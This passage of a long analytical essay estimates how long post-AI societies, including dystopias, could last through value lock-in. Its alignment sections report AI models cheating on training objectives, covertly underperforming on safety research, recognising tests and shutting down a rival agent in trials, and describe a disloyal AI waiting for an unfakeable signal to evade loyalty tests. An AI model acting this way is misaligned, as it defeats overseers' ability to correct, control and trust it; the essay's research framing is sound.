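| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

If the value per year is constant, the expected total is proportional to 1/r, where r is the annual chance that the difference ends, so cutting r to a tenth multiplies the total by ten. If the value per year grows with the cube of time, cutting r from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the total by ten thousand, because the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. With cubic growth, a difference that lasts twice as long produces 16 times the total value, because civilisation reaches eight times as many stars by the end and value accumulates for twice the time. More generally, when value per year grows as the nth power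 of time, the total scales as 1/r^(n+1), so linear growth gives 1/r².

The fourth power applies only over part of the range of r. When r is high, the difference usually disappears before settlers have gone far, and Earth supplies most of the value. When r is around one in a million, the difference often lasts until settlers have filled the Milky Way, which takes 1.3 million years. Stars are much sparser beyond it. Tarsney also leaves out the expansion of the universe, because it does not affect which grant is better. It would matter when comparing societies that last for billions of years, because it limits how much space they can reach. Once a civilisation has filled that space, extra time again adds value in proportion.

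Where value grows with the fourth power of duration, differences in durability matter far more. In the opening example, with a 90% chance of the good society and a 10% chance of the bad one, the expected value was zero when the bad society lasted nine times as long. If both societies expand from the start at the same speed, with equal and opposite value per star and nothing of value afterwards, the bad one needs to last only about 1.7 times as long, because 1.7⁴ is about 9.

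Tarsney's calculation treats civilisation as better than its absence for as long as it exists. He raises the worry that civilisation might persist but cycle or wander between good and bad conditions, in which case the expected value of keeping it going could be close to zero. He doubts this, since the good and bad parts would have to cancel almost exactly. Such cancellation is indeed unlikely, but the sum could just as well be negative. In the earlier example of alternating societies, good years occur 9% of the time, and good and bad years are worth +1 and −1, so the average year is worth −0.82.

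### Disputes about constant rates

Even a low extinction rate, if it stays constant, makes survival over very long periods extremely unlikely. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends earlier models of extinction risk to a wider range of patterns, and its default settings include a permanent minimum risk of 1 in 10,000 per period. In the online discussion of this work, the commenter who proposed the ignorance model points out that, if a period is a year, the chance of surviving a further million years is about 10⁻⁴³. The chance would be the same even for a civilisation that had already survived two million years.

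Muñoz Morán answered that the same setting implies a 99% chance of surviving each century, that a lower figure might be more realistic, and that risk could also rise. Both descriptions of the setting are correct. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 seems modest over a human lifetime but makes extinction almost certain over geological time, so intuitions about yearly risk are a poor guide to long durations.

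*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that one error inflating estimates of the value of survival is confusing cumulative risk with risk per period. For an even chance of surviving a billion years, the risk per century has to average about 7 in 100 million. Anyone who can't believe the risk would be that low should give little weight to futures that long. But *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that we know too little to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. If he is right, there must be a substantial probability that the risk per century is tiny. Forecasters can start from either intuition but have to check it against the other.

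Tarsney defends the constant rate partly as a cautious simplification. He notes that separate space settlements protect best against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are minor threats compared with engineered diseases or hostile AI, so spreading through space may lower risk less than many people expect. The dangers that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so even if we solve them, new ones may keep the total risk from falling. His constant rate also begins only a thousand years from now, by which time an unusually dangerous period may be over.

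A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* offers an economic reason to expect risk to decline. As societies get richer and smarter, they can spend more on survival, and they should keep doing so until further safety costs more than it is worth. The stopping point would depend on how much value the future holds and how expensive safety is. The argument also applies to bad societies, since a dictator who expects to live forever has a strong reason to buy more security for the regime.

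The best-known model with a changing rate is the "time of perils", in which risk is high for a while and then drops. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad first works out the constant case, where a century is worth v, the risk per century is r, and the value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. If the risk drops to a lower level s after N dangerous centuries, the value becomes

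(1 − (1 − r)^N) × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − s)/s.

With r at 20% and s at 0.1%, two dangerous centuries give a future worth about 641 centuries. Fifty dangerous centuries give a future worth just over four centuries, because humanity would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching safety. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains that, for this reason, arguing that reducing risk is overwhelmingly important requires a short period of danger (fewer than 50 centuries) followed by very low risk (under 1% a century). Thorstad finds the usual arguments for expecting this unconvincing.

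In a critique of Tarsney's model, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object to its assumption that nullifying events begin only after the effect has lasted a thousand years, which a sceptic about persistence would never grant. Tarsney could answer that p already measures the effect that remains at that point, but the objection still matters for the size of p. If events erased the effect at a rate of 1% a year during the first millennium, and Tarsney's figure for p did not account for this, p would have to be 22,000 times smaller. Because of the fourth power, the threshold for r would then fall only by a factor of about 12, to roughly 1 in 90,000 a year.

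Friedman and colleagues also point out that effects can fade without any single event ending them. Their example is a campaign that teaches a generation of leaders to avoid nuclear war. Its lessons disappear as those leaders retire. If an effect shrinks by a steady fraction each year, that fraction can be added to r. If forgetting comes in bursts, or stops once a lesson becomes law, the calculation would need a different curve.

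Friedman and colleagues' most serious objection is to how Tarsney handles uncertainty. He gives at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to cubic growth and, if that happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to a rate no higher than one in a million a year. These small probabilities are enough to make the research grant worth about 47 times as much as the public-health grant. He then adds a one-in-a-million chance that civilisation uses each star's energy to run vast numbers of happy simulated minds, which raises the figure enormously. But he assumes that in all other cases the average value of settling a star is not negative. The objection is that equally vast numbers of suffering minds are possible, and that even a tiny probability of them could make that average negative. Friedman and colleagues do not think this overturns Tarsney's conclusion, but an estimate of whether the future is good has to include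 the chance of such suffering.

Tarsney worries that minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs may be deciding the result, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. On pessimistic inputs, the cases that put the research grant ahead might have a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. To measure the problem, he suggests excluding the best and worst outcomes up to some small probability, and finding how large that probability must be before the ranking of the options changes. The same test works for durations. In the example where a 10% chance of durability accounted for 99% of the expected duration, no reasonable cutoff would change the result. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of permanence had accounted for that 99%, many people would reject the estimate, although the formula treats both cases alike.

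The right value of r also depends on which feature of the world has to persist. Tarsney expects nullifying events to be more frequent for reforms of institutions or values than for survival, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. MacAskill and *AGI and Lock-in* argue that AI could greatly reduce this difference by letting institutions keep the same values for millions of years. If so, a change in values made around the arrival of AGI could have a far lower exit rate than any reform in history.

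## Estimating how long a post-AI society could last

No government has lasted anywhere near a million years, so a forecaster who relied on history alone would expect post-AI societies to be short-lived. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that history is weak evidence here, because AI could remove most of the things that have ended or transformed past regimes. It discusses four overlapping examples: foreign intervention, ageing, new technology and rebellion.

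### Why past societies changed

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a society without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders to attack or unsettle it. No world government has ever existed, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that the technology to run one is recent, so the lack of past examples is weak evidence about the future.

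Every ruler also ages and dies, and the successor may want something different. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems don't age. However, an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years without ageing, presumably because something else usually removes dictators first. If coups, wars and elections together have a 5% chance of removing a ruler each year, even an ageless ruler would last only 20 years on average. AI would therefore have to deal with nearly all the causes of losing power at once to make a regime last.

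New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop at technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has made every major invention. They might stop mattering sooner, because a new invention changes who is in charge only if rivals are already fairly evenly matched. A coalition with most of the world's wealth and any number of loyal AIs could adopt the invention too.

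Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. AI soldiers and officials that shared the regime's goals would not defect, and with enough of them the regime could defeat a revolt by everyone else.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, adds that past governments could not monitor most of what happened in their territory and that droughts or shortages often upset their plans. Better technology would help with both problems. He also notes that most governments today want to improve people's lives, which gives them a reason to keep changing things. That reason would weaken once a society had made most of the improvements it could.

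### How an institution run by AI could keep its goals

Removing old causes of change is not enough if an institution's goals shift over time. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution founded to pursue a lasting goal, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons or honouring a particular religion. It has to record the goal, protect the record, defend itself and find staff who will act on the goal.

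Writing is a poor way to record a goal. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology. If whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer) becomes possible, a society's founders could store their own minds to answer such questions. Otherwise, they could spend a long time teaching an AI how they would want it to handle difficult cases.

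The institution must then keep the stored mind from decaying. Finnveden estimated what it would take to preserve a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, for a billion years. In ordinary computer memory, each bit has about a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day. Suppose the institution stores each bit five times and resets all five copies to the majority value every day. An error then becomes permanent only if at least three of the five flip on the same day, with a probability of about 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or 3 × 10⁻³². A petabyte contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits and a billion years contains 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so the chance of even one permanent error is about 1 in 10,000. With three copies instead of five, there would be about two million permanent errors.

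This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an earthquake could destroy all five copies together. The institution could therefore keep all five copies at each of five sites, which would take 25 times the storage of a single copy. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and staff replace it within a day, the chance that all five fail together at some point in a billion years is about 0.04%. The extra storage would be a small burden if the archive held only the minds of a few decision-makers, but a heavy one if it held all of a civilisation's data.

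Preserving an institution's goals is useless if the AI systems that work for it don't pursue them. Getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with no serious rivals would face an easier version. It could make do with AI of about human ability and use slow, expensive methods, because no competitor would be moving faster with less reliable systems. Imperfect alignment might also be good enough, since founders might prefer an AI that shares most of their values to a long line of human descendants whose values could drift further with each generation.

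Even loyal AIs might drift as they learned about the world. The institution could guard against this by starting fresh copies of the original mind whenever an important question arose. The copies would each learn only what they needed to know, hear the evidence in different orders, and then compare their conclusions. AIs that needed long experience for their work would answer to less-experienced supervisors, and the institution would often reset routine workers to an earlier, tested state. MacAskill compares the arrangement to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

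The institution could also test an AI's loyalty by simulating a crisis and watching what it does. A disloyal AI might wait for a signal that testers can't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. To catch it, supervisors would have to watch it closely whenever such a signal appeared or be able to read its thoughts. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make the necessary sacrifices could eventually build AIs transparent enough for this.

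Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity worldwide mainly because they can throw up enough dust to block sunlight for years. AIs with nuclear power or large energy stores could wait for the dust to clear. Human enemies would be harder to ignore, but the institution could assign an AI to watch each of them. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. One decade at those rates would cut the yearly cost to between $290 and $14,600 per person watched.

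Finnveden and colleagues suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space. It could still let people vote to change its policies. The main uncertainty they mention is cybersecurity, because a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single hack that a decentralised world would survive.

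They think the arguments about storage and defence are solid. They are less sure that the AIs would stay loyal, because they know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are therefore most confident about a stagnant society on Earth. Complex life on Earth will probably die out within one or two billion years as the Sun changes. To last longer, a society would probably have to develop space travel, might meet aliens, and would depend on physics that people have studied for only a few centuries. Leaving aliens aside, they put the chance that a trillion-year society is feasible at better than even, or at least 20% on a cautious view.

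### Lasting societies without a single ruler

The argument so far relies on an institution that dominates the world. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill describes several other ways for values to last, some of which need no dominant power. Two rival countries, for example, could build all their military and police AIs to obey a treaty between them, as long as each could check how the other's systems worked.

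Immortality could let the same people hold power indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could also last without immortal leaders if it designed its citizens to approve of it, since it would not need to spy on them. Even in a free society, if parents and companies choose the values of the children and AIs they create, each generation may inherit the prevailing morality more faithfully than any has before. That could end the kind of progress that depends on young people disagreeing with their elders.

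People might also make their own values permanent. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might lead more moderate people to permanently remove their ability to consider views their community finds abhorrent. Some changes would remove the desire to reverse them. For example, someone who makes themselves want to obey a religious teacher, and want to keep that desire, is unlikely to undo the change.

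The same technologies could instead speed up change. People who can redesign themselves may value novelty, and a group that freezes its values may lose out to groups that keep adapting. This objection is strong if the adaptable groups can take what the frozen one has, but much weaker if defence is far easier than attack, which MacAskill thinks may be true of star systems. Whoever claimed a system first could then hold it indefinitely, even if their values were uncompetitive. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every reachable galaxy beyond it. The first division of space could therefore happen soon after AI transforms industry, and it might never be reversed. However, nobody knows whether star systems are that easy to defend, and on Earth, castles and trenches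 gave defenders only a temporary advantage.

Values might also become entrenched gradually, through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may have begun such a process in the 18th century. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States leads in developing superintelligence and builds some of those values into institutions run by AI, the values could last far longer.

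MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, and he attributes most of the reduction to things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25, and removing a third of it could mean that a very well-informed observer in 2100 would put the chance of the good outcome at either 79% or 21%. It could also mean a one-in-three chance that everything will be settled by 2100 and a two-in-three chance that nothing will. The estimate is therefore compatible with no permanent regime existing by 2100. MacAskill does not derive the figure, so it is best treated as his overall judgement.

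### Rivals, decay and mistaken reasoning

Karnofsky calls his own discussion of lock-in underdeveloped. His main doubt is whether competition between societies would end, since he thinks technology is less likely to eliminate it than to eliminate ageing or natural disasters. A government with total control at home might still have to keep changing to avoid defeat by other societies. Competition could end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained the equivalent of a lead of several centuries, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements proved easy to defend. Even if competition continued, its outcome might be predictable. In Karnofsky's version of the Darwinian view, it might fill the galaxy with the most aggressive and hard-working beings.

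Hanson (2022) argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, but it "consistently rots" as the systems around it change. A world of immortal beings could also still contain many competitors.

The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would not only be immortal but would also keep its original mind unchanged and consult it for decisions, whereas firms replace their staff and programmers rewrite old software. This protects the stored goal well but the working system less well. If the world has changed greatly, the original mind has to learn a lot before it can judge anything, which gives it more chances to drift.

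Hanson also doubts that any one power will take over. He thinks the only scenario MacAskill offers that might allow this is "foom", in which a single AI very quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. MacAskill's later essay argues that a takeover could happen more gradually, because accelerating AI progress would turn a small national lead into a decisive one. Finnveden and colleagues need only assume that most of the world's economic and military powers could agree to found an institution together. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that lock-in is likely than against the claim that it is possible.

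The computer engineer Wei Dai has raised the harder problem of mistakes in reasoning. Suppose a civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much happiness as possible, and one of its AIs finds an argument that a new kind of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but none of the civilisation's AIs notices because they all share a flaw that makes it convincing. The institution and its stated goal survive, but nearly everything it makes becomes worthless. Restarting the original mind does not help if it has the same flaw.

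Finnveden answered that a civilisation could be "unreasonably conservative". It could restrict most of its AIs to narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and forbid anything that resembled philosophy, though he thought this would be a bad idea. Dai replied that developing technology safely often requires answers to philosophical questions, so the two may be hard to separate. He also argued that whether a society can be kept stable matters less than how much value it would lose in the process, if the only way to do it would lose 99% of the value it could have achieved.

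Finnveden suggests that a civilisation that wants to keep thinking could repeat important reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AIs review it. He expects open-minded civilisations with plenty of time to get most things right. This is plausible where experience eventually reveals mistakes, but less so in ethics, where a civilisation may never discover that it was wrong. Dai's example also shows that an estimate of duration has to specify what lasts, since a government, its official goal and the value it produces could each last a different length of time.

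Aliens would matter only on very long timescales. Hanson expects a civilisation from Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which first contact is also probably billions of years away. A society could therefore last for millions of years without meeting anyone. After contact, its survival would depend on whether settled space is easy to defend. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach, so a society that controlled those galaxies by then would never meet another outsider.

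The speed of light creates a problem much earlier, because a message takes tens of thousands of years to cross the Milky Way and no central authority could supervise the whole galaxy. A society that only wanted to survive could stay in a few neighbouring star systems. If it wanted to spread further, it could give each group of settlers a complete copy of its values, along with rules for resolving later disagreements. Each colony would then have to avoid drifting from those values on its own. With 100 billion colonies and a one-in-a-billion chance that each drifts in a given million years, about 100 would drift. This hardly matters if every star system is easy to defend, but if attack is easier, one aggressive colony could undo the whole arrangement.

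### Whether developers can set and keep an AI's goals

The loyalty of the AIs is the least certain part of the case, and developers now have some direct evidence about it. Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

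Anthropic's risk assessments have become less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, one reason was how models behaved in extreme, controlled tests, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent.

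Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the independent evaluator METR, then reviewed part of that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For the question of durability, the reason for the low rating matters more than the rating, since the safety of an AI that can't do much harm is no evidence that anyone could keep a far more capable one loyal for a million years.

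Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training AI from human feedback, is more pessimistic in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. If he is right, people who used today's training methods to found a lasting institution might preserve the wrong goal.

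Two findings also raise concerns about using AIs to check other AIs. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* discusses OpenAI's finding that one of its models did worse on tasks framed as safety research, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that a newer model showed more signs of recognising tests.

AI loyalty in most situations would not be enough. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current AIs try to do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he thinks there is about an 80% chance that this will remain true up to early superintelligence. But he also thinks that misbehaviour on the few remaining inputs could create more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. Rare failures matter even more over long periods. If an institution's AIs make a billion important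 decisions a year and betray it in one out of a trillion, the first betrayal comes after about a thousand years on average. Having several AIs check each decision would help a great deal if their failures were independent. But exact copies would tend to fail on the same inputs, so redundancy may do little to protect their judgement, even though it works very well for stored data.

None of this shows that stable goals are impossible. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a well-resourced institution could eventually achieve them, while Hubinger and Christiano worry mainly about a much shorter period. But the extra time helps the institution only if its founders are still in control. If people deploy powerful AI before they solve alignment, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AIs would probably end up ruling the world. Such AIs might create a lasting society of their own, since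 they could copy themselves exactly, but they would still need to align any new, more capable AIs they built.

### When lock-in might become possible

MacAskill's estimate for this century depends on AGI arriving well before 2100, which recent evidence makes more likely. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

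The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded by shortening its timelines. Its researchers now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on these forecasts, puts the chance that AI capable of fully automating AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and warns against treating that year as the default.

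Other forecasters expect AGI much later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the median forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, was 2050. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR published its findings. The panel may also be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated that progress the most.

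The disagreement matters little to whether lock-in could happen this century, since even 2050 would leave fifty years to build lasting institutions, but it matters more to how well people can prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Life extension, designed minds and space settlement might arrive within a few years of each other, leaving people little time to see the effects of one before deciding about the next.

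### Whether anyone would build a lasting society

Many people would have reasons to make some part of society permanent. Rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and eliminate rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. People with better motives might want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, or permanent protection for free debate. A very rich society could pay for such things without making anyone noticeably poorer.

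Leaders might also want stability for themselves. If AI makes political and technological change much faster, a human ruler could face centuries' worth of upheaval in one lifetime and would need unusually strong institutions to survive it. Once those institutions exist, making them last ten or a hundred times longer might take little extra effort. Finnveden and colleagues also think that values could stabilize without anyone planning it if people stop dying, there is nothing left to invent, and AIs compete equally well whatever their goals.

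Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, however, that almost nobody may want an institution they could never change, and they think getting the many parties to agree would be a bigger obstacle than cost. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued that we know too little about the best possible future to aim directly at one, and that locking in today's best guesses could make their errors permanent. A society that agreed with him might still lock in protections against tyranny so that it could keep learning. Hanson thinks this is dangerous, because any central power strong enough to protect open reflection could also end it.

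Karnofsky adds that a society that rejects lock-in has to keep rejecting it, while one that favours it might need only a few years to make it permanent.

A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the probability that a lasting society is feasible and the probability that someone will build one if it is. Suppose the forecaster accepts the cautious 20% for the feasibility of a trillion-year society and thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone would build it. The combined probability is 0.2%, which still adds two billion years to the expected duration. Raising the chance that someone would build it to 50% increases this to 100 billion years.

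## Comparing the durability of good and bad societies

A forecaster can judge whether the future is good on balance without knowing exactly how long any society would last. In the simplest calculation, it is good on balance if the odds of the good society exceed its exit rate divided by the bad society's exit rate. If AI made every society a thousand times more durable, that ratio would not change, so the expected value of the future would be much larger in magnitude but keep the same sign.

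The techniques described in *AGI and Lock-in* do not inherently favour good or bad societies. Reliable storage and loyal AI staff could protect a constitution that guarantees free speech as easily as one that forbids it. Any difference in durability must come from other factors, such as who wants the society to continue and how open it is to change.

### Three kinds of dystopia

Ord sorts lasting dystopias into three kinds by how many of their members want them: undesired (nobody), enforced (some), and desired (most).

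The EA Forum entry on dystopia illustrates undesired dystopias with the blogger Scott Alexander's thought experiment about a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but the others will kill anyone who stops the shocks alone or refuses to help with the killing.

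This society would end if its citizens could agree to stop on the same day and trust each other to do it. AI should make that easier, because AI systems could negotiate for millions of people at once and check that they all keep their word. But settlers scattered across the galaxy might be too far apart to reach an agreement. The citizens might also have handed enforcement of the rules, including the killing, to AI police. If nobody had the authority to call the police off, the killing would continue even after a unanimous vote to stop.

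North Korea is arguably a small-scale example of an enforced dystopia. Past regimes of this kind ended through revolts, coups, defeat in war or a successor with different aims. Loyal AI soldiers, ageless rulers and a single world government would prevent most of these endings, but the rulers could still fall out with each other, lose control of their AIs or change their minds.

The entry's example of a desired dystopia comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People gradually hand over their work to AI agents or digital copies of themselves, which turn out not to be conscious. Competition might cause this if minds that feel pleasure and pain cost more to run. The resulting civilisation is highly advanced but contains nobody whose welfare matters, although its inhabitants may insist that their lives are going well. The dystopia would end only if they discovered the problem and cared about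 it. AI could help them investigate consciousness, but they would have little reason to do so if they thought they had already settled the question.

That civilisation is worth about zero on most views, so the only loss from its lasting a long time is the value of what could have replaced it. A desired dystopia could also be far worse than nothing if its citizens are content and the suffering falls on beings with no say, as it does on many farmed animals today. Popular support would keep such a society going just as it would a good one. Any argument that good societies last longer because people want to keep them therefore applies only to comparisons with undesired and enforced dystopias.

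### The case that good societies last longer

Even a very stable society may occasionally face a crisis, such as a split among its leaders, that gives ordinary people a chance to replace it. Most people in a good society would try to repair the damage, while most people in an enforced dystopia would try to replace the system. If such crises come every 10,000 years on average, and end good societies 10% of the time and bad ones 90% of the time, good societies last 100,000 years on average and bad ones about 11,000.

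The good society's ninefold advantage depends on crises reaching the population. If the bad society's rulers can shield their subjects from 99% of crises, that society lasts about 1.1 million years, eleven times as long as the good one.

Undesired dystopias are more fragile because nobody has an interest in keeping them. One successful agreement would end the electric-shock society, and nobody would want to bring it back.

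Cooperation can also make a society more stable. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), use a model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain how. In the model, a rich minority rules a poor majority that might revolt. When a revolt looks likely, the rich offer to share their wealth rather than risk losing it. But the poor know that the rich can take the money back once the danger passes, so they reject the offer and revolt. Giving everyone the vote solves this problem, because the majority can then set taxes itself and the rich would find it hard to withdraw the vote later.

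The rich have a reason to make this deal only while a revolt could succeed. Goldstein and Salib accept that surveillance might make revolts impossible, but they reply that new technology might also give ordinary people powerful weapons, and that the AIs that keep order might have their own goals and demand a share of the wealth. Neither possibility clearly favours good societies, because such weapons would threaten good governments too, and AIs that bargain for themselves could unsettle any regime that relied on them.

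Free societies might also outgrow their rivals. In a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan observes that totalitarian regimes have trouble innovating. One that shuts out foreign ideas will fall behind, and its neighbours may eventually be able to remove it at little risk. This advantage would shrink if AI did the inventing, since a closed regime would no longer need free-thinking scientists, and it would disappear under a world government, which would have no rival states.

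### The case that bad societies last longer

Dictators can often prevent their own removal, while elected leaders usually have to accept it. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55, which he attributes to regular turnover. Dictators may be getting older because medicine has improved or because they have become better at keeping power. However, these figures describe rulers rather than political systems, and a democracy may survive partly because it replaces its leaders.

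Even a dictator needs some supporters. Goldstein and Salib explain this with selectorate theory, in which leaders try to please the smallest group whose backing keeps them in office. In a democracy that group is about half the voters, and the cheapest way to please so many people is to provide things everyone can use, such as roads and schools. A dictator can buy the loyalty of a few generals and officials with private rewards. Goldstein and Salib conclude that democracies serve their people better. But the theory also gives a reason to worry that dictatorships could be more durable after AI, because loyal AI soldiers and officials could shrink the necessary group almost to nothing. A ruler could then stay in power even after losing almost everyone's support.

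Good societies also tend to stay open to change, which means they can change for the worse. *Stable totalitarianism*, an online overview of the problem, points out that a totalitarian regime would have to take several unlikely steps to become permanent, starting with gaining dominance over much of the world. These obstacles make such a regime less likely to arise in any given century, but they wouldn't make it end sooner once it existed. An open society faces the risk again every century, so if the risk is 1% a century, its chance of avoiding such a regime for 10,000 years is only 37%.

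Technology could also change what the subjects of a bad regime want. Caplan suggests that a regime might use brain scans to find secret sceptics in the ruling party, drugs to make people docile, or genetic tests to exclude independent thinkers. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill says that a dictatorship after AGI is much more likely to have citizens designed to approve of their ruler than citizens who secretly hate the regime.

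Caplan's one consolation is that a regime with docile subjects could achieve its aims without extreme brutality. If he is right, the most durable dictatorships may be less cruel than those that rule by terror. Forecasters should therefore be careful about assuming that a regime would be both as durable as the one in *Brave New World* and as cruel as the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Caplan's reasoning doesn't apply if the rulers want suffering for its own sake, or if their economy depends on it.

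A good society could use the same methods to keep its citizens loyal, but only by taking away some of their freedom. Its principles may therefore rule out one of the most effective ways to last.

### What ended totalitarian regimes

Caplan argues that twentieth-century totalitarianism could have lasted much longer. Only a crushing military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had listened to his generals, who favoured a less aggressive foreign policy.

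Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors softened the system. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming and reduced the role of Maoist ideology in daily life. Caplan thinks these leaders changed course because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because communism's failures forced them to. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. The Soviet Politburo might have prevented the collapse of 1991 by considering only hardliners when it chose Gorbachev in 1985.

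He thinks succession produced reformers mainly because senior officials were the most likely to see for themselves how much better life was abroad. This left totalitarian regimes with a dilemma, because contact with other countries would weaken the next generation's faith in the system, while isolation would leave the regime poor and backward. A totalitarian world government would avoid the dilemma, since it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as secure.

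Caplan stresses that there is little evidence, since the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so interconnected that they count as roughly one case. He nevertheless gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. Cheap genetic screening for personality would lower his 5% estimate to 3% if parents controlled the screening, or raise it to 10% if governments regulated screening extensively.

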